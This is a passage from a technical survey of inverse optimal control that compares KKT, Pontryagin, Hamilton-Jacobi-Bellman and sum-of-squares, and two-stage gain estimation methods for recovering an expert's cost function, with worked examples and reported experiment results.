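λ̇ + Σ θ_i ∂φ_i/∂x + (∂f/∂x)ᵀ λ = 0 and Σ θ_i ∂φ_i/∂u + (∂f/∂u)ᵀ λ = 0,

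and they minimise the integral of the squared residuals over the recording.

This minimisation is itself a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, with state z = (θ, λ) and control λ̇. The dynamics are linear, since the weights θ stay constant and λ changes at the rate λ̇, and the cost is the squared residual, which is quadratic in z and λ̇. Solving the Riccati equation, a matrix differential equation, backwards in time gives a matrix P(0) such that z(0)ᵀP(0)z(0) is the smallest total squared residual achievable from a given z(0). The analyst then fixes one weight and minimises this expression over the other weights and the initial costate, which is a small least-squares problem.

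Johnson and colleagues compared their method with three others, all of which solve the forward problem repeatedly. Mombaur and colleagues' method is bilevel and minimises the distance between trajectories. The other two, one by Abbeel and Ng and one by Ratliff and colleagues, come from inverse reinforcement learning and compare feature totals. The test systems were a random linear system with a quadratic cost, a unicycle that steers at constant speed, and an elastic rod held at both ends, where position along the rod takes the place of time and the weights are the rod's stiffnesses. Each method received one perfect trajectory per trial. The table gives the average error in the weights over 50 trials, with the computing time in brackets.

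| System | Johnson and colleagues | Mombaur and colleagues | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00000006 (4 s) | 0.07 (280 s) | 0.17 (68 s) | 0.70 (117 s) |
| Unicycle | 0.00003 (2 s) | 0.03 (448 s) | 0.51 (63 s) | 0.52 (280 s) |
| Elastic rod | 0.00004 (1 s) | 0.03 (95 s) | 0.89 (9 s) | 0.97 (15 s) |

The advantage in speed is convincing, but the advantage in accuracy is less so, because the comparison used perfect data and a correct list of features, and a residual method is exact under those conditions. The bilevel method also used a basic derivative-free search instead of the stronger algorithms that Mombaur and colleagues recommend. Its predicted trajectories were still very good, with a squared error of about 0.00001 on the linear system, so noticeably wrong weights can evidently produce almost the same behaviour.

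In a second experiment, the true cost contained a term missing from the features. When this term was large, all four methods performed about equally well. As it shrank, the errors of the other three levelled off while the new method kept improving, except on the rod, where the numerical solver limited all four methods. Johnson and colleagues did not test noisy measurements or wrong dynamics, and their method does not allow limits on states or controls. They also say it is unclear which observations would make the method fail.

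### How this relates to the KKT method

Johnson and colleagues call their own method "KKT" when they discuss the results, which is largely justified. If we divide time into short steps of length Δ and replace the dynamics with x_{k+1} = x_k + Δ f(x_k, u_k), each KKT residual is Δ times the corresponding continuous-time residual, with (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/Δ in place of λ̇. Apart from the treatment of the final state, the two least-squares problems become the same as Δ shrinks. They can differ when sampling is coarse, because the KKT method discretises the problem before deriving the optimality conditions, while the Pontryagin method discretises afterwards.

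Eliminating the costates makes a bigger difference. The KKT methods and the method of Johnson and colleagues spread the error over all the equations, so the estimated costates may violate their recursion. Eliminating the costates enforces the recursion exactly and leaves all the error in the stationarity condition. The choice can matter a lot unless some cost fits perfectly, in which case it makes no difference.

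The expert who dawdles and then rushes has controls −2, −6 and states 10, 8, 2. With the control weight fixed at 1, the KKT estimate was q = 0.07. Enforcing the costate recursion gives λ_2 = 4q and λ_1 = 20q, which leaves the residuals −4 + 20q and −12 + 4q. Their sum of squares is smallest at q = 0.31, more than four times the KKT estimate from the same data. Neither value explains the behaviour. Because the estimates can differ this much, an analyst who compares weights across studies should check which residual each study minimised.

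Bilevel methods can use the minimum principle too: Pontryagin differentiable programming differentiates these equations to find how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights.

### Running the costate forward

The costate recursion normally starts at the end of the horizon, which is awkward when the expert is still acting or the analyst does not know when the plan ends. The online method of Molloy and colleagues runs it in the other direction. If the matrix ∂f/∂x is invertible, the recursion can be solved for the later costate:

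λ_{k+1} = ((∂f/∂x)ᵀ)⁻¹ (λ_k − Σ θ_i ∂φ_i/∂x).

Every costate is now a known linear function of the weights and the initial costate λ_0. In the two-step example, it is convenient to include the constant q·x_0² in the cost. Then λ_1 = λ_0 − 20q and λ_2 = λ_0 − 28q, and the stationarity conditions become

λ_0 − 20q = 12 and λ_0 − 28q = 4.

Subtracting gives q = 1, and λ_0 is 32. The calculation does not use the plan's length, so it would be the same for a longer or infinite plan that began with these two moves.

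In general, let α be the vector that contains the p weights and the n components of λ_0. The stationarity condition at step k takes the form M_k α = 0, where M_k depends only on the recording up to that step. The sum of squared residuals is αᵀQ_kα, with

Q_k = Q_{k−1} + M_kᵀM_k.

The problem therefore stays the same size however long the recording is. An ordinary KKT method adds n unknown costates for every recorded step, but this method always has p + n unknowns. Q_k, a square matrix with p + n rows, summarises all the past data, so the analyst can delete each observation after adding it to the matrix. Total computing time grows in proportion to the length of the recording, whereas Molloy and colleagues put the growth for their 2018 method, which processes the whole trajectory at once, at the cube of the length.

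The method fixes the first weight and removes the corresponding row and column from Q_k. If the remaining matrix has full rank, the estimate is unique and comes from solving one linear system. More data cannot reduce this rank, so once the estimate is unique it stays unique. If an object rests on its target throughout the recording, the matrix never reaches full rank, because the weights drop out of every equation.

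When a control is at its limit, the stationarity condition need not hold, so the method leaves that step out of Q_k. It still runs the costate recursion through the step, because the limit does not change the recursion. The steps before and after the constrained period therefore share the same unknown λ_0, and the analyst can combine them.

Skipping steps loses information. Suppose the expert can move at most 5 units at a time, so that the controls are −5 and −2.5. Only the second stationarity condition, λ_0 − 30q = 5, remains, and it cannot determine q. A KKT method given the horizon would find q = 1 from the same recording. When several controls have separate limits, the method skips the whole step even if only one control is at its limit. As with KKT methods, noise can make a control at its limit look unconstrained, which adds a misleading equation to Q_k.

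Molloy and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with exact optimal trajectories. The first used the dynamics of the two-step example over a longer horizon, with weights of 1 on squared distance and 5 on squared control. The method found the weights in 1.2 milliseconds from the first two moves, −3.58 and −2.30. The 2018 method took 3.4 milliseconds and needed the whole trajectory and its horizon.

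The second simulation modelled an aircraft's pitch, with three states, two control surfaces and five weights. At least one control was at its limit from step 6 to step 33, and the method returned the correct weights from step 35 onwards. When Molloy and colleagues varied the limit, their method, which carries the costate through the constrained steps, always needed fewer steps than a version that started afresh after the constrained period.

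The requirement that ∂f/∂x be invertible means that different present states must, to first order, lead to different next states under the same control. A differential equation sampled at regular intervals satisfies this because it can be run backwards, but a system whose state stores past inputs does not. For instance, if the expert dislikes abrupt changes of control, the analyst has to add the previous control to the state to penalise them. The next value of this variable is the current control, whatever its old value was, so ∂f/∂x has a row of zeros and is not invertible.

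Near-singular matrices also cause numerical problems. If a state variable halves at every step without control, the forward recursion doubles any error in its costate at every step, so after 30 steps the error has grown about a billionfold. The method is therefore safest for short recordings or for systems that do not settle quickly on their own.

### Partial recordings and the recovery matrix

Jin and colleagues also reduce the unknowns to the weights and one costate, but they keep the costate just after the recording ends. The usual backward recursion then gives all the earlier costates without inverting ∂f/∂x. The recording can start and stop anywhere in the trajectory. Whatever the expert did or planned after it ends affects the equations only through this last costate.

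Substituting the recursion into the stationarity conditions gives

H · (θ, λ_end) = 0.

H is the recovery matrix. It has p + n columns and m rows for every recorded step, where m is the number of controls. In the two-step example, let the control weight r be unknown as well. After the first move, H has the single row (8, −12, 1), which stands for 8q − 12r + λ_2 = 0. After the second move the unknown costate is λ_3, and the rows are

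(12, −12, 1) and (4, −4, 1).

Subtracting one from the other gives q = r, and then λ_3 = 0. The analyst recovers the cost and also learns that the expert put no further cost on where the object ended up.

The weights are determined up to scale if H has rank p + n − 1, because all solutions are then multiples of one another. In the example this rank is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Each step adds m rows, so at least (p + n − 1)/m steps are needed, and more if the trajectory is uninformative. New data cannot lower the rank as long as ∂f/∂x is invertible at the new step. If the rank rises to p + n, only the zero vector solves the equations, and no cost built from the assumed features fits the trajectory.

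A recording that only just passes the rank test provides no check on the assumptions. For the dawdling expert, the first control gives λ_1 = 4 and the second gives λ_2 = 12, so 4 = 16q + 12 and q = −0.5. This solution fits the recording exactly, but it describes an expert who likes being far from the target and has to be 2 units away from it after the second move. With as many equations as unknowns, almost any behaviour has an explanation like this, which only further data can refute.

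Real data are noisy, so H almost always has full rank and the exact test is useless. Jin and colleagues instead look at its singular values, which measure how much H stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The smallest singular value is close to zero if some cost fits well, and the second smallest is much larger if only one cost does. The algorithm keeps adding steps until H has more rows than columns and the ratio of the second smallest to the smallest exceeds a threshold. It then computes the weights by least squares, with their sum fixed at 1.

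Their first experiment compared the recovery matrix with KKT methods on a noise-free LQR problem with two states, one control and 100 steps. The trajectory settled within about ten steps, so the KKT results depended on where the recording started. When it started at step 1, the KKT methods needed 25 steps of data to find the weights, and when it started at step 3, they needed 60. When it started at step 6, 54 or 84, they settled on wrong weights, one of them negative, until the recording reached the end of the trajectory. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps from every starting point.

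The KKT methods failed because they treated each fragment as a complete plan and so set the last costate to zero. This is the same mistake as inferring q = 1.5 from the first move of the two-step example. The KKT conditions do not force this mistake, since the extra end multiplier that Menner and colleagues later used serves the same purpose as Jin and colleagues' last costate.

In the second experiment, a simulated two-link robot arm moved between two poses in 2,000 steps. The cost had a weight of 0.6 on the squared torque of the first joint and 0.4 on that of the second. Jin and colleagues added noise to the recorded motion, computed the torques from it, and started the algorithm at almost every point of the trajectory. With a threshold of 100, the averages were:

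| Standard deviation of the noise | Steps needed | Relative error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |

With perfect data, three steps could in principle be enough. The error did not grow with the noise because the algorithm used more data when the noise was higher. This is useful, although the features were exactly right and the threshold has to be chosen by judgement. At the middle noise level, Jin and colleagues found thresholds between 100 and 600 suitable, which they could tell because they knew the true weights.

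They also added up to four irrelevant features, the third and fourth powers of the torques, whose correct weights are zero. With all four, the algorithm needed 414 steps instead of 101, and the average error rose from 0.0017 to 0.0032. So an analyst who is unsure of the features can include extra ones, but will need a longer recording. However, if a second cost function built from the longer list can explain the same trajectory, the rank never reaches p + n − 1, no matter how much of the trajectory the analyst records.

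### Unknown dynamics and Koopman models

All these equations contain the derivatives of f, so they require a model of the system. One way to learn a model from data is to use the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the state change over time. The operator is linear even when the dynamics are not, but it usually acts on infinitely many functions, so the analyst chooses a finite list of functions ψ(x), called observables, and fits a linear model to them.

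Liang, Hao and Mou (2023), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control*, let a neural network choose the observables. Their model is

ψ(x_{k+1}) = K_x ψ(x_k) + K_u u_k, x_k = C ψ(x_k),

where the matrices K_x, K_u and C come from least squares. The derivatives of the dynamics are then C K_x ∂ψ/∂x and C K_u. The algorithm inserts them into the costate equations and estimates the weights and costates together. As it works through the recorded segments, it updates the matrices, the network and the weights in turn. The segments can come from any part of a trajectory, because the costate after each one is left free.

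In a noise-free pendulum simulation with true weights 2, 1 and 1, a network with 1,254 hidden nodes estimated 1.71, 1.24 and 1.05, and one with 2,086 nodes estimated 1.96, 1.05 and 0.98. These results are good for an unknown system, but the network is large for a pendulum with two state variables. Liang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights only in an idealised limit, with infinitely many hidden nodes, time between observations approaching zero and no error in reconstructing the state.

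Learning the dynamics from the expert's own demonstrations is also risky. Suppose x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k and the expert always chooses u_k = −x_k/2. The model x_{k+1} = x_k/2, in which the control does nothing, predicts the recording perfectly, but the derivatives it supplies to the costate equations are wrong. Liang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the recorded controls are not a linear combination of the observables. A consistent expert may well violate this assumption, especially if the observables come from a flexible network. A separate exploratory recording, like the one Qu and colleagues use for linear systems, would avoid the problem.

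The cost can also be written in terms of the observables. If the cost is ψ(x)ᵀQψ(x) + uᵀRu and the lifted dynamics are linear, the inverse problem becomes an inverse LQR problem, even though both the dynamics and the cost may be nonlinear in the original state. If Q is positive semidefinite and R is positive definite, the forward problem is convex in the lifted coordinates, so Pontryagin's conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Aalto University's *Inverse Optimal Control* (2026), which describes a research project on predicting human motion, proposes this combination and notes that researchers have only partially explored it.

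The effect of a control often depends on the state, which a fixed matrix K_u cannot express. For example, a unicycle's forward speed moves it in whatever direction it faces. A bilinear model, in which controls multiply observables, can express this dependence. For a unicycle at position (x, y) with heading h, suitable observables are x, y, h, cos h, sin h and 1. The rate of change of x is the speed times cos h, the rate of change of cos h is minus the turning rate times sin h, and the others are similar. After the analyst inserts the recorded controls, the costate equations are still linear in Q, so least squares still applies.

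However, the bilinear forward problem is no longer an LQR problem, and Pontryagin's conditions are again necessary but not sufficient. The observables also make the weights ambiguous. Since cos²h + sin²h = 1, adding the same weight to both squares changes the cost by a constant without changing the behaviour, so data on the unicycle cannot determine that added weight.

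## Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman methods: finding a cost and a value function together

A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) method searches for the expert's cost and the corresponding value function V at the same time. The analyst usually needs V only to certify that the demonstration is globally optimal.

### How the pair certifies a demonstration

For a candidate cost and a candidate V, define the gap at step k as

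D_k(x,u) = ℓ(x,u) + V_{k+1}(f(x,u)) − V_k(x), with V_N = ℓ_N.

When V is the true value function, the gap is the extra cost the expert incurs by choosing u in state x and then acting optimally. The pair certifies a demonstration if the gap is nonnegative for every admissible state and control, and zero at every recorded state and control. In continuous time the gap is ℓ + ∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂x)ᵀf, and the conditions are the same.

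In the two-step example with q = 1, the gap is u² + V_1(10 + u) − 60 = 2.5(u + 6)² at the first step and 2(u + x/2)² at the second. Both gaps are nonnegative and equal zero on the recording.

In the inverse problem, q and V are both unknown. Let V_1(x) = px². The last move then requires

qx² + u² + q(x + u)² − px² ≥ 0 for all x and u, with equality at x = 4, u = −2.

The equality gives p = 1.25q + 0.25. The left-hand side is then a quadratic form whose matrix has the rows (0.75q − 0.25, q) and (q, 1 + q). For the form never to be negative, this matrix must be positive semidefinite, so its determinant cannot be negative. The determinant is −0.25(q − 1)², so q must be 1.

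If no cost fits exactly, the analyst minimises the total gap along the demonstration. This total is an upper bound on how much more the demonstration costs than the best possible behaviour under the recovered cost. For the wrong guess q = 2, the demonstration costs 80 and the optimum 72.7, so the smallest total gap is 7.3. For the expert who dawdles and then rushes, with the control weight fixed at 1, the gap is smallest at q = 0.30, close to the 0.31 from enforcing the costate recursion and far from the KKT estimate of 0.07. Even at q = 0.30, the behaviour costs 60.4 when 34.7 was achievable, which is a clear sign that the assumed cost is wrong.

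### Costs that make every behaviour optimal

The zero cost passes the test with V = 0. So does a much larger family of useless costs. Take any function W, and let the running cost be W(x) − W(f(x,u)) and the terminal cost W. The total is

[W(x_0) − W(x_1)] + [W(x_1) − W(x_2)] + … + W(x_N) = W(x_0).

Neighbouring terms in the sum cancel, leaving W(x_0), which no control can change. Every control is therefore optimal, and with V = W the gap is zero everywhere. In the two-step example, W = x² gives the running cost −2xu − u² and a total of 100 whatever the object does.

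A short list of features often excludes telescoping costs by accident. The one above needs the product xu, which is not a feature in the example. An analyst who wants a flexible cost needs another safeguard. In *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) normalise the gap instead of the weights, by requiring its integral over a region of states and controls to equal 1. A telescoping cost fails this requirement however large its weights are, because its gap is always zero.

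A longer paper, *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (2014), proves that the normalisation excludes the zero cost if the system can travel between any two states of the region within a fixed time. Without this condition, the normalisation can fail to exclude it. The paper gives the example of a point that can only move to the right along a line, where ever steeper functions V satisfy the normalisation with a cost of zero while the average gap on the data shrinks towards zero.

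The normalisation cannot distinguish the true cost from the true cost plus a telescoping one, because both have the same gap. To choose between them, Pauwels and colleagues favour sparse costs. They penalise the sum of the absolute values of the cost's coefficients (the ℓ1 norm), which tends to set many coefficients to zero.

One of their test problems shows how the penalty works. A point x in a disc moves with velocity u until it reaches the edge, at a running cost of |x|² + |u|². The optimal control is u = x, and the gap is |u − x|². For any c, the cost |x|² + |u|² − 2c x·u has the same gap and the same optimal control. In two dimensions the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 4 + 4|c|, which is smallest at c = 0, the true cost. But if the expert's cost had been |u − x|² (c = 1), the penalty would still have favoured c = 0. The penalty therefore relies on the assumption that the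 expert's cost is sparse, which the data cannot confirm.

Other spurious costs depend on the data. If the expert always follows some rule u = π(x), the cost |u − π(x)|² explains the behaviour perfectly with V = 0, but it only restates the rule. A polynomial that is zero at each recorded point and positive elsewhere also fits perfectly. Pauwels and colleagues compare this to overfitting. They recommend using demonstrations from many starting points, and they restrict the cost by limiting its degree and applying the sparsity penalty.

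### Polynomials and sums of squares

The certificate contains infinitely many inequalities, one for each pair of state and control. To make it computable, Pauwels and colleagues assume that the dynamics are polynomial and that polynomial inequalities g_i ≥ 0 describe the allowed states and controls. Their method then has four steps.

1. Choose a degree for the cost ℓ(x,u) and one for the value function v(t,x), and treat all the coefficients as unknowns. Polynomials are only one class of nonlinear costs, but the analyst does not have to design features by hand.
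2. Write down the gap, which is also a polynomial, with coefficients that are linear in the unknowns. Require it to be non-negative for all allowed states and controls, and require its average over the recorded points to be at most ε.
3. Replace "non-negative" with a stronger condition that a computer can check, using sums of squares.
4. Minimise ε + λ‖ℓ‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, subject to the normalisation and to v = 0 at the end of the horizon.

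It is hard in general to decide whether a polynomial is ever negative, but a sum of squares never is. The gap 2(u + x/2)² from the two-step example is a sum of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀGm for some positive semidefinite matrix G, where m is a vector of monomials such as 1, x, u and x². The two-by-two matrix that forced q = 1 was such a G.

To use the limits as well, the method tries to write the polynomial as s_0 + Σ s_i g_i, where every s_i is a sum of squares. A polynomial of this form is non-negative wherever all the g_i are. Conversely, Putinar proved that, under a compactness condition, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the allowed set has this form, although the s_i may have high degrees.

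The result is a semidefinite program, with a linear objective, linear constraints and matrices that must be positive semidefinite. It is convex, so a solver does not get stuck in local minima.

True value functions often have kinks, which polynomials can only approximate. With complete trajectories, the guarantee still holds, because any v that satisfies the inequality gives a valid lower bound on the achievable cost. A poor approximation only makes ε larger. With only sampled points, the average gap could be small at those points and large between them. Pauwels and colleagues prove that for n independent samples, this sampling error is at most of order 1/√n with high probability. The constant depends on the polynomial degree, so a more flexible cost may need more data.

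### What the polynomial experiments found

In the simplest test, a point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and leaves the interval between −1 and 1 as fast as possible. The true cost is 1 per unit of time, and the value function is 1 − |x|. With 100 sampled points and polynomials of degree 16, the method without the penalty found a near-perfect certificate for a completely different cost. With the penalty, at λ = 1, it recovered the constant cost. The gap was larger near the value function's kink at x = 0.

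Pauwels and colleagues then tested the method on three problems: a fastest exit from a disc, the disc problem with cost |x|² + |u|², and a fixed-horizon problem with T = 1, in which the control accelerates an object and the cost is quadratic. The candidate costs had degree 4. The disc problems used 70 coefficients and 20 sampled points, and the fixed-horizon problem used 35 coefficients and 50 points. In every case, some value of λ gave an accurate estimate, and without the penalty the method failed completely. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.1 to the controls, the estimates were still reasonable and improved with more data.

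The longer paper adds a harder system, the Brockett integrator, which has three states and two controls. A change of coordinates makes it equivalent to the unicycle. The task was to reach the target in minimum time, and the method again recovered the constant cost from among 126 coefficients.

These results are encouraging for such a large class of candidates, but the true costs had between one and four nonzero coefficients, which is ideal for a sparsity penalty. The best λ could also be identified only by comparison with the true cost. In practice, Pauwels and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests how well a cost explains held-out data. Cross-validation would not distinguish between costs that have the same gap.

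The longer paper also analyses a case in which even perfect data do not determine the cost. A point travels to a target at a speed u of at most 1 and incurs a cost of 1 + (α/2)u² per unit of time, with α unknown. If α is above 2, the best speed is √(2/α), so a speed of one half implies that α is 8. Full speed is optimal for every α from 0 to 2, so if the point travels at full speed, the certificate is valid for all of these values.

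### Linearly solvable problems

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoid much of this ambiguity by restricting the control cost instead of the state cost. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.) In their setting the system moves at random when left alone, from x to y with probability p(y|x). The expert changes these probabilities to π(y|x) and pays for the difference, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/p). There is also an unknown state cost q(x). For this control cost, the minimisation in Bellman's equation has an explicit solution:

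π(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) e^{−V(y)}, and V(x) = q(x) − log Σ_y p(y|x) e^{−V(y)}.

If we write z = e^{−V}, the equation for V becomes linear in z, which gives the class its name.

The inverse method first estimates V from the observed transitions by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem. It then computes the state cost as q(x) = V(x) + log Σ_y p(y|x) e^{−V(y)}. Suppose an uncontrolled system would go to A or B with equal probability, and the expert goes to A four times out of five. The ratio of 4 to 1 means V(B) − V(A) = log 4, or about 1.39. The method doesn't need to solve the forward problem, and Dvijotham and Todorov reported that it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms.

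The policy determines the cost here because the control cost and its scale are already fixed. A telescoping term would normally depend on the control, and the model does not allow another control-dependent term. The weakness is that the expert must behave randomly in exactly the way the model assumes. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* points out that strong assumptions about how behaviour is distributed do not always hold in practice.

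### Random dynamics and occupation measures

Two recent estimators drop this assumption about the expert's randomness and return to the sum-of-squares approach. Both assume that the expert minimises an expected discounted cost over an infinite horizon, the expected value of Σ α^t ℓ(x_t,u_t) with α between 0 and 1.

The theory uses occupation measures, which record how much discounted time the expert spends in each region of states and controls. The expected total cost is the integral of ℓ over this measure, so even a nonlinear control problem becomes a linear program with the measure as its unknown. The measure must be consistent with the dynamics, and V is the multiplier on that constraint.

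*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (November 2025) uses known features φ with unknown weights θ. Its gap is

D(x,u) = θᵀφ(x,u) + α E[V(x⁺)] − V(x),

where x⁺ is the random next state. The estimator minimises the average gap on the data, requires D ≥ 0 everywhere, and excludes trivial solutions by requiring the integral of D to be at least 1. The features can be any sufficiently smooth functions, which the estimator approximates by polynomials.

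The analyst must know the probability distribution of the next state, and this distribution must vary smoothly with the current state and control, in a sense that excludes deterministic systems. The starting states must cover the whole state space, the expert must follow one fixed deterministic policy, and the measurements must be exact. Short recordings are enough even though the expert plans over an infinite horizon. At the optimum the gap is zero at every state the expert visits, so the result depends on which states the data cover but not on how often each one appears.

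The main theorem is a consistency result. As the polynomial degrees and then the number of trajectories go to infinity, the expert's average gap under the estimated cost goes to zero with probability one, so in the limit the estimated cost explains the expert's behaviour. The weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights in the class fit, and the paper does not establish when this condition holds.

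The experiments covered three systems:

- **A linear system with a quadratic cost.** For 400 randomly chosen costs, with 128 trajectories of four steps each, the errors in the weights were close to zero.
- **A temperature controller** with radiative heat loss, which grows with the fourth power of the temperature. For 100 random costs, with 32 trajectories of two steps each, the errors shrank as the polynomial degree rose.
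- **An inverted pendulum.** The error levelled off after about 100 samples, at around 5% with a gap polynomial of degree 6 and 2% with degree 10. More data did not help, because the polynomial approximation had become the bottleneck.

The pendulum was deterministic, so it violated the smoothness assumption, which suggests that this assumption is stronger than necessary. In a further test, the expert's pendulum differed from the analyst's model by 5% in two coefficients and had random disturbances. A controller that optimised the estimated cost did better than a neural network trained to copy the expert from a starting point outside the range of the demonstrations. This supports the usual argument for recovering a cost, but it was a single test from one starting point.

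The February 2026 paper, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, allows deterministic dynamics and noisy measurements, provided the noise is independent of the states and controls and has a known distribution. It also replaces the requirement on starting states with the weaker requirement that the recorded steps cover the states the expert would visit later.

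The two-step example shows why noise needs a correction. Suppose the analyst records the second move many times, always from x = 4, with noise of variance σ² in the measured control. With the control weight fixed at 1, the average gap for a candidate q is

4(q − 1)²/(1 + q) + σ²(1 + q).

The noise term grows with q, so it lowers the estimate. With σ = 1, the minimum is at q = 0.79 instead of 1, however many recordings there are. If the analyst knows σ², subtracting the noise term moves the minimum back to q = 1.

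The 2026 estimator makes this correction for polynomials of any degree. The data enter the objective only through moments, which are averages of products of the states and controls. The noisy second moment of a control, for instance, is the true one plus σ². Since the noise distribution is known, the analyst can solve a triangular system of equations for the true moments. The dynamics supply further equations, which predict the moments at each step from those at the step before. The estimator combines both sets of equations by weighted least squares. The estimated moments converge to the true ones up to an error that depends on how well polynomials approximate the dynamics, and the paper proves that the full method is consistent.

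### What carries over to a finite horizon

The gap condition also applies to fixed-horizon problems. The analyst takes α = 1, uses a separate V_k for each step, and sets the last one equal to the terminal cost. Pauwels and colleagues did this in continuous time in their fixed-horizon test, using a polynomial in time and state. The moment correction should also carry over, with moments for each step.

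A discounted infinite-horizon problem has the same value function V at every step, so the analyst can pool all the data to estimate it. With a finite horizon, the value function can change between steps. Data from step 3 then provide little information about V_7, and the demonstrations have to cover the relevant states at every step. The consistency proofs would also need reworking for a finite horizon because they rely on a single policy and value function.

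The discounted estimators are also unsafe to use without modification on a finite-horizon expert. The expert in the two-step example uses a feedback gain of 0.6 and then 0.5. A stationary problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost has one constant gain, so no stationary quadratic cost fits both moves. The estimator would attribute the effect of the approaching deadline to the cost.

### Estimating the cost while the expert acts

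Another group of HJB methods gives up the inequality over all states and works with equations along the recorded path. They usually assume that the control enters the dynamics linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and that the running cost is Q(x) + uᵀRu over an infinite horizon. The optimal control then has a closed formula, and the gap is zero along the path:

u = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇V(x) and Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇V(x)ᵀẋ = 0.

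Multiplying the formula by R makes both equations linear in Q, R and V. If Q, R and V are each a weighted sum of known functions, every recorded instant adds linear equations for the weights. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2019) use these equations to estimate the cost, the value function and unknown parameters of the dynamics while the expert is still acting. They fix one control weight to set the scale. The analyst can combine data from different trajectories because the weights of V apply to all of them, whereas the online Pontryagin method of Molloy and colleagues estimates a costate that belongs to one trajectory.

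Joint estimation works only if the equations have a unique solution. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, point out that this fails for some systems, including some linear ones with non-diagonal quadratic costs. Their own algorithm splits the problem, much as gain-first methods do for linear systems. It first adjusts R and V by gradient descent until the control formula reproduces the expert's controls. It then keeps R and V fixed and integrates the HJB equation over short intervals:

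∫ Q(x) dt = V(x at the start) − V(x at the end) − ∫ uᵀRu dt.

Every term on the right is now known, so least squares gives Q. Integration removes ẋ, so the analyst doesn't need to know f. If g is known, the expert's data are enough. Otherwise the analyst needs a second copy of the system to experiment on, and must first use reinforcement learning to solve one forward problem for an arbitrary cost. If the gradient descent ends in a local minimum or leads to a Q that takes negative values, the algorithm restarts from another guess.

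In their first simulation, the system had two states and one control, with Q = x_1² + x_2² and R = 1. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe fixed R at 0.8, which only changes the scale. The algorithm returned

Q = 0.525x_1² + 0.274x_1x_2 + 0.803x_2²

instead of 0.8(x_1² + x_2²), yet this cost reproduced the expert's feedback gains to within about 0.0003.

The equations explain the difference. The control acts only on x_2, so the formula for u contains only the slope of V in that direction. V can be ax_1² + 0.8x_2² for any a, and the HJB equation then gives

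Q = 2ax_1² + (0.8 − 2a)x_1x_2 + 0.8x_2².

The true cost corresponds to a = 0.4. The algorithm started from a = 0.266 and ended near 0.263, because the expert's controls contain no information that could correct the initial guess. In this example, a joint method would find the true cost if it left out the term x_1x_2, but would have no unique solution if it allowed that term. Splitting the problem makes each stage solvable, but the answer then depends on the initial guess. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe accept this because they count any cost that reproduces the expert's policy as a solution.

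These methods also provide a weaker guarantee. Equations that hold along one path prove global optimality only if they also hold in states the path doesn't visit, which depends on whether the chosen functions describe the value function V correctly there.

### How the computation grows

For the sum-of-squares methods, the largest matrix G has one row for each monomial of up to half the gap's degree. With n variables, counting states and controls, and a gap of degree 2d, this is (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows:

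| States plus controls | Rows at degree 4 | Rows at degree 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 56 |
| 5 | 21 | 252 |
| 10 | 66 | 3,003 |
| 21 | 253 | 65,780 |

The last line corresponds to a robot arm with seven joints, each with a position, a velocity and a torque. At degree 10, its matrix has more than two billion distinct entries. Pauwels and colleagues could handle five variables at degree 10 with reasonable time and memory. At a fixed degree, the matrix grows much more slowly than a grid, whose size multiplies with every added variable. But value functions with kinks need high-degree polynomials. In discrete time the dynamics raise the degree further, because the degree of V(f(x,u)) is the degree of V times that of f. For the temperature controller, a V of degree 4 would give a gap of degree 16 without further approximation.

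The November 2025 estimator uses a solver that works with the gap's values at selected points instead of treating every entry of G as an unknown. This is faster and more stable, but the paper still lists higher-dimensional systems as future work. The path-based methods need far less computation because they solve only for the weights. For a quadrotor's rotation, with six states and three controls, Jabbari Asl and Uchibe used only nine functions for V and 21 for Q. Keeping the number this small depends on choosing the right functions for V in advance.

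## Two-stage pipelines: estimate the feedback gain, then the cost

A two-stage pipeline first estimates the expert's feedback law and then looks for a cost that makes this law optimal. The standard version applies to linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problems, where the feedback law is a gain matrix that can be estimated by ordinary regression. All the optimal control theory is in the second stage, which uses the estimated gain instead of the demonstrations.

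### Stage one: regress the controls on the states

Let the dynamics be x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, with n states and m controls, and let the expert use u_k = −K_k x_k. Over an infinite horizon the gain K is the same at every step, so the analyst can pool the whole recording. With the recorded states as the columns of a matrix X and the controls as the columns of U, least squares gives

K = −U Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹.

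The inverse exists only if the recorded states include n linearly independent vectors. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume this condition, which they call persistent excitation. They argue that random disturbances in real systems usually make the states varied enough to satisfy it.

Over a finite horizon, the gain changes from step to step, so each step needs its own regression. A single demonstration gives m equations per step for the mn entries of K_k, so the analyst needs at least n demonstrations from different starting points. The two-step example has one state and one control, so one demonstration is enough, and the gains are 6/10 = 0.6 and 2/4 = 0.5.

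### Stage two: find a cost for which the gain is optimal

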